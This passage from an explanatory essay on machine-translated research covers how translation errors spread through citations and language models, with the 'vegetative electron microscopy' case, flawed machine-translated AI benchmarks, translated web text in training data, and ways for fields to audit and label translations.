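| Hedges | *pourrait réduire la douleur* (could reduce pain) | reduces pain |
| Limits on a finding | *chez les femmes seulement* (in women only) | (missing) |
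| Statistical terms | *médiane* (median) | mean |

Negated findings deserve a separate check, since even the professionals in Sarti's experiment often missed a deleted "no" in this kind of sentence. A reader can search the source for every negative word and find its counterpart in the English. Hedges need the same check, because a translation that changes "could reduce" to "reduces" is still good English but turns a suggestion into a finding. The reader can also list the paper's technical terms and search for each one to see whether the translation uses the same word throughout.

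A reader who doesn't know the source language can still check parts of a translation. Digits, units and equations are often legible in the original, so the main results table is easy to compare. Many foreign papers have an English abstract that the authors wrote or approved, which gives a second account of the main finding. If a citation will rest on one or two sentences, the reader can translate them again with a different model and email a colleague who reads the language, or the paper's author, to ask whether the translation is accurate. This is more useful than rereading the English.

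When citing a paper read in machine translation, it helps to cite the original, as ChinaXiv Translations also advises, and to add how you read it. A note might read, "In Chinese; read in a DeepSeek translation, 3 December 2026; results table compared with the original; no Chinese speaker consulted." A later reader can then trace a mistake to the translation before other papers repeat it. If a machine's English appears in quotation marks, readers may think the author wrote it, so it is better to paraphrase, or to quote the original and mark the translation as a machine's.

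A translator who posts a whole translation needs the copyright holder's permission unless the work is in the public domain, according to arXiv's help page *Translations*. arXiv also asks for a title that names the original work and its author. For an author's own paper in two languages, the help page *Submissions in Languages Other Than English and Multiple-Language Submissions* suggests putting both versions in one PDF and stating the languages in the comments field. That field is also a good place to name the translation tool and say which parts the author checked.

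## How translation errors persist in a research field

When a reader misquotes a machine-translated paper, the mistake can spread through a whole field if others repeat it and nobody who could notice it checks the original. Researchers have traced one nonsense term through journals and language models, and have measured how far translation errors distort a set of AI tests. The larger worry, that whole fields may come to believe things that aren't in their sources, still rests mostly on inference.

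### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a Japanese paper reports that a compound is stable below 40 °C, and a translation changes "below" to "above". An English-speaking chemist repeats the translated claim in a review. Another author reads only the review and cites the Japanese paper for the same claim. Two English papers now seem to support it, although neither author has read the original.

Such an error can last a long time because few readers are able to find it. If a fraction $b$ of readers know the language, and a fraction $c$ of those look up that sentence in the original, the chance that the error survives $n$ readings is

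$$(1 - bc)^n$$

If 2% of readers know Japanese and one in ten of those checks the translation, one reading in 500 would expose the error. It would have a 90% chance of surviving 50 readings and a 37% chance of surviving 500. The 2% and one-in-ten figures are guesses, but in a field where almost nobody knows the language, more readers hardly help.

Shared software makes this worse. Imagine five research groups, each with a 5% chance of misreading a given sentence. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more of them get it wrong is about 0.1%. If all five use the same translation, it is 5%. The average group is no less accurate than before, but the groups can no longer correct one another. When the errors of $n$ readers have a correlation of $\rho$, the readers are worth only

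$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty readers with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two, and so do two hundred.

Using several models helps if they make errors in different places, as they mostly did in Metzger's audit of Pali scripture. It doesn't help when they all learned the same error from the same web pages, so the agreement between models in the Stanford preprint was weak evidence of accuracy.

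### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A scanning electron microscope makes an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. "Vegetative" describes growing cells or the non-reproductive parts of a plant, so there is no such thing as a vegetative electron microscope. Yet Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) reported in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the term in April 2025.

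According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist using a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from waste water and flagged it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then found it in several other papers, most of them with authors in Iran. By then the phrase had been in print for about five years, although any microscopist could have spotted the error without knowing a foreign language. A translation error that made scientific sense would presumably go unnoticed for longer.

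There are two explanations for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy." Magazinov suggested a scanning error. In a 1959 article printed in two columns, "vegetative" appears directly across from "electron microscopy," and software that reads straight across the page joins them. The other explanation is a mistranslation from Persian. The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royeshi*) differ by a single dot, so one slip in typing or reading would be enough to produce the wrong English word.

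Snoswell and colleagues, at Queensland University of Technology, tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the old articles to continue. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, from two different companies, still had the error. The team judged that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the team could trace it only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3.

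Because the prompts came from the scanned articles, the test shows that the models had absorbed the faulty scan, but not that any author got the phrase from a model. Freethink goes too far in describing the test as seemingly proving Magazinov's theory that the phrase passed from the scan into a model and then into papers. Two papers had already used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and Snoswell and colleagues themselves attribute those two uses to the Persian word.

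Comments on Language Hat's blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* give further support for the Persian explanation. One commenter points out that many of the papers put the abbreviation SEM, for scanning electron microscope, right beside the phrase. One paper even gives the model of the instrument. An author or translator who started from the right abbreviation and the wrong Persian word would write this. The concentration of Iranian authors also fits, since people use GPT models worldwide and an error spread mainly by the models should have appeared in papers from many countries.

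| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A scan joined the two columns | The words stand side by side on the printed page, and a search for the phrase finds the article | Strong |
| Models learned the phrase from that scan | Completions by GPT-3 and later models, but not by earlier ones | Strong; Common Crawl as the route is an inference |
| The Persian dot put the phrase into Iranian papers | The two spellings, "SEM" beside the phrase, papers older than GPT-3 | Good but circumstantial |
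| Models carried the phrase into later papers | It became more common in the 2020s | Weak, since authors may have copied one another |

The 2017 and 2019 papers had the term in their English captions and abstracts, which suggests that the main text is in Persian. Checking the Persian word would strengthen the third row. An extra dot would mean that the authors mistyped it; otherwise, the human or machine translator made the mistake. Snoswell and colleagues do not report checking this.

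Copying probably explains much of the later spread. Retraction Watch calls the phrase a "fingerprint" of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers or places on their author lists. The ibuprofen paper matched a Persian advertisement offering authorship. So the case is a poor guide to how often honest researchers pass on a translation error.

Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing odd phrases and problems with peer review and references. MDPI corrected the term in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper, saying that its editor took the term as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

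That defence was wrong because the material under the microscope was cellulose made by bacteria. The Elsevier paper was a review, and the phrase appears where it summarises an earlier Iranian study. A Language Hat commenter who compared the two found that the earlier study had used the correct term. The review had therefore misreported the study, and anyone who relied on the review would have passed the error on. Little harm followed, since specialists can guess the right word.

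### Errors in translated AI tests

AI research has its own version of this problem. Developers test how well models work in other languages largely by machine-translating English tests. In May 2026, Thellmann and colleagues measured the damage in EU20, a set of five well-known tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Every group that uses the set inherits the same errors.

One question in the French version is about a 14-year-old boy who is embarrassed because he has grown breasts. The French begins with *il* (he) but ends by asking about *cette patiente* (this female patient). This makes the boy's gynaecomastia, or breast growth, look like ordinary female development, so a model that reasons correctly from the last line could choose the wrong answer. Another French question places a period from 600 to 1450 C.E. before the Common Era. In a Slovenian ethics question, two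 different answers became identical, so nobody could tell which one was right.

To estimate the effect, the researchers took 651 translated questions from three of the tests and had LLMs mark which translations contained errors. They compared eight other models' accuracy on the flawed and clean questions, adjusting for language, test, model and whether the model had solved the English original. Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on the flawed translations. Among questions the model had answered correctly in English, it was 6 to 11 points lower.

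With GPT-5.2 as the marker, 63% of the translated answers involved a flawed question, so the overall loss was roughly

$$0.63 \times 6.8 \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

If a model scores 70% in English and 62% in translation, about half of the gap may therefore come from the translators' software rather than the model's weakness in the language. This result is a correlation, though, and hard or unusual sentences may be difficult both to translate and to answer. The adjustments would catch only part of that.

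The ranking of the eight models barely changed when the researchers estimated their scores without the errors. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it also explains how the errors go unnoticed. They lower every model's score by a similar amount, so comparing models can't reveal them.

Translation can also inflate test scores. Kunz (2026) notes in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* that translated tests tend to be easier than tests written in the language itself. Thellmann and colleagues cite work that found the same, especially in low-resource languages. A translated test could therefore understate a model's ability in French and overstate it in Swahili, but the size of each effect is unclear.

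### Translations in training data

Errors can also persist because developers train new models on text that older ones translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. They found that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations scored on an automatic quality measure, which suggests machine translation. On average, a translated sentence existed in four languages for the ten languages with the most text and in 8.6 for the ten with the least.

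Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced a large part of all web text in lower-resource languages. They inferred this from quality scores because web pages rarely identify their translators. The pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots were common, so the share today could be very different. Much of the text was also not science. In a sample of the most widely translated sentences, nearly all came from shallow articles on subjects like being happy or owning a boat, probably written to earn advertising money.

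Kunz tested the effect of such text by training small models on English that the LLM Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages. The study compared them with models trained on the same amount of native English. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On native web pages, the model trained on native English scored 15.3, while the best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish, scored 21.0. Better translations generally produced better models.

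The gap is partly an artefact, because the test pages came from the same collection as the native training text. It was much smaller on other kinds of writing. The translated texts also had a smaller vocabulary, with 351,000 to 611,000 distinct words compared with 836,000 in native English. This could affect specialist terms, which are mostly rare, but Kunz measured language and not whether the models had learned false facts.

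Other evidence suggests that translated text does more good than harm where little else exists. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a model trained on educational web text machine-translated into nine languages. On reasoning tasks in those languages, it matched or beat models such as Llama 3.2 while using about a tenth of the data. This is compatible with Kunz's result, because Kunz compared translations with plentiful native text, which many languages lack. The nine-language project also started from carefully chosen English instead of the advertising pages that Thompson's team found. But an average score on reasoning tasks can't show whether the model also learned a few hundred wrong terms.

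Wikipedia raises a related problem because benchmark makers take sentences from it. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) simulated what would happen if LLM text entered such a benchmark. The researchers kept the English sentences of a translation benchmark, replaced the versions in other languages with GPT-4o-mini translations, and scored several translation systems against them. Most systems scored higher than before, and their ranking could reverse. A system can score higher in this setup by resembling GPT-4o-mini, whether or not either translation is correct. The experiment does not show how much of Wikipedia is machine-translated.

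There is some evidence for each step of the feedback loop: machine translations fill parts of the web, developers train models on the web, and the quality of those translations affects what the models learn. The full loop, in which a mistranslated term enters a model and reappears in later translations, is still an inference. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not evidence of it, because the error that Snoswell and colleagues found in the models came from the scan rather than a translation.

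### From shared errors to false beliefs

These studies counted papers, sentences and test scores. None measured what share of a field's members depend on translations they cannot check, or traced a mistranslation to a false conclusion that the field accepted. The studies of AI tests come closest, because a whole community demonstrably works from the same faulty text. The errors change the numbers that community publishes, but they did not change the main conclusion people draw from those numbers, which is which model is best.

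Measuring dependence on translation would not be hard. A team could draw 200 citations of foreign-language papers from one field's journals and ask the citing authors how they read each paper. Bilingual colleagues would then compare each citing claim with the original paper. The team would also need a baseline, because authors misreport papers in their own language too. One Language Hat commenter, who reviews manuscripts, routinely finds papers cited for things they do not say, and sometimes for the opposite. If, for example, authors misreported 10% of English sources and 12% of translated ones, translation would be a small part of the problem.

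### The evidence that translation adds

The strongest argument for relying on imperfect translations is that researchers would usually ignore the untranslated work otherwise. If results published in other languages differ from those published in English, a field whose members read only English already shares an error, and no audit of translations would find it.

Including machine-translated trials can make a review more accurate even when one of them is mistranslated. Suppose ten English trials find an average benefit of 6 points and five equally large Chinese trials find 3 points, so the average across all fifteen is 5. A review that leaves out the Chinese trials reports 6, which is 1 point too high. If the review includes them through machine translation, and a lost "not" turns one trial's benefit of 3 points into a harm of 3, the average is 4.6, which is only 0.4 too low.

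The comparison comes out differently if the error changes a trial's weight. If the translation calls a standard error a standard deviation, as in the example in the previous section, one Chinese trial gets 100 times its proper weight and the average falls to about 3.3, a worse result than leaving out all five would give. Reviewers can therefore accept translated evidence fairly freely as long as no single trial dominates the result, and should have a speaker of the language check any trial that does.

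The argument is weaker for claims that rest on one source. If the only description of a rare disease or a historical text is in a language nobody in the field reads, the field has only the translation, with no other sources to dilute its mistakes.

### What a field can do

A field can start by auditing a random sample of claims from papers that cite translated sources. If members of a learned society check 60 such claims against the originals and find three wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a plausible range from 1% to 14%. The auditors should separately check the most-cited translations, because an error there reaches the most people. LLMs can't yet replace human checkers. In the study by Thellmann and colleagues, the best LLM marker, GPT-5.2, matched only 44% of the errors that professional translators had marked.

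Makers of AI tests can also avoid translation. For *MedErrBench*, a medical test in English, Chinese and Arabic, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew the cases for each language from sources written in it, and two clinicians reviewed every item. They still found problems in about 12% of the Arabic items, including outdated procedures, so native text needs checking too. Because the questions differ between languages, the results also can't be compared exactly.

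Each translated claim should link to the original sentence, or at least the page. The arXiv rule has authors supply the English beside the original, which covers new papers there, but older literature and readers' own translations need the original alongside too. Links raise $c$, the share of bilingual readers who check, but do not affect $b$. More readers check because they can find the sentence in seconds instead of going to the library.

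A shared glossary can help catch mistranslated specialist terms. If it pairs *robeshi* with "scanning", software can flag any English version that has another word in that place. This would miss a typing error in the Persian itself, so a second check should look for phrases that do not belong. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) proposes detecting expressions that are unusual for a paper's journal or field, and "vegetative electron microscopy" is one such expression. Two specialists should approve each glossary term, because a wrong entry will be repeated in every translation that uses it.

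When someone finds an error, the field needs a public record of it. An entry for the microscopy case might look like this, with the translation details invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original term | میکروسکوپ الکترونی روبشی |
| Faulty English | vegetative electron microscopy |
| Correct English | scanning electron microscopy |
| Where it appeared | Abstract and caption of figure 2 |
| Translated with | Name and version of the model, date |
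| Papers that repeat it | A list, with the date on which each journal was told |

The last line matters most, because correcting the first paper leaves every copy in place. The Problematic Paper Screener, developed by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, already does part of this. It searches 130 million articles a week for known suspect phrases, including this one. It grew out of work on "tortured phrases", bizarre synonyms such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, 2021) treated as hints of machine-written papers. Such a search finds only errors that somebody has already reported. It also would not work for the Japanese compound, because "stable above 40 °C" is an ordinary phrase.

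Every published translation should also carry a label with the model, its version and the date. If users later discover that one version drops negations, the field can find everything it translated. Labels that software can read would let developers leave machine translations out of training data or give them less weight. This is safer than deleting every page that contains a bad phrase, which, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, would also remove the articles explaining the error. There is some reason to expect labels to work. Thompson and colleagues report that the builders of another web collection used simple rules that recognise common website translation plug-ins, and removed most of the translated text in some low-resource languages. Text pasted from a chatbot leaves no such trace, so the person who posts it would have to add the label.
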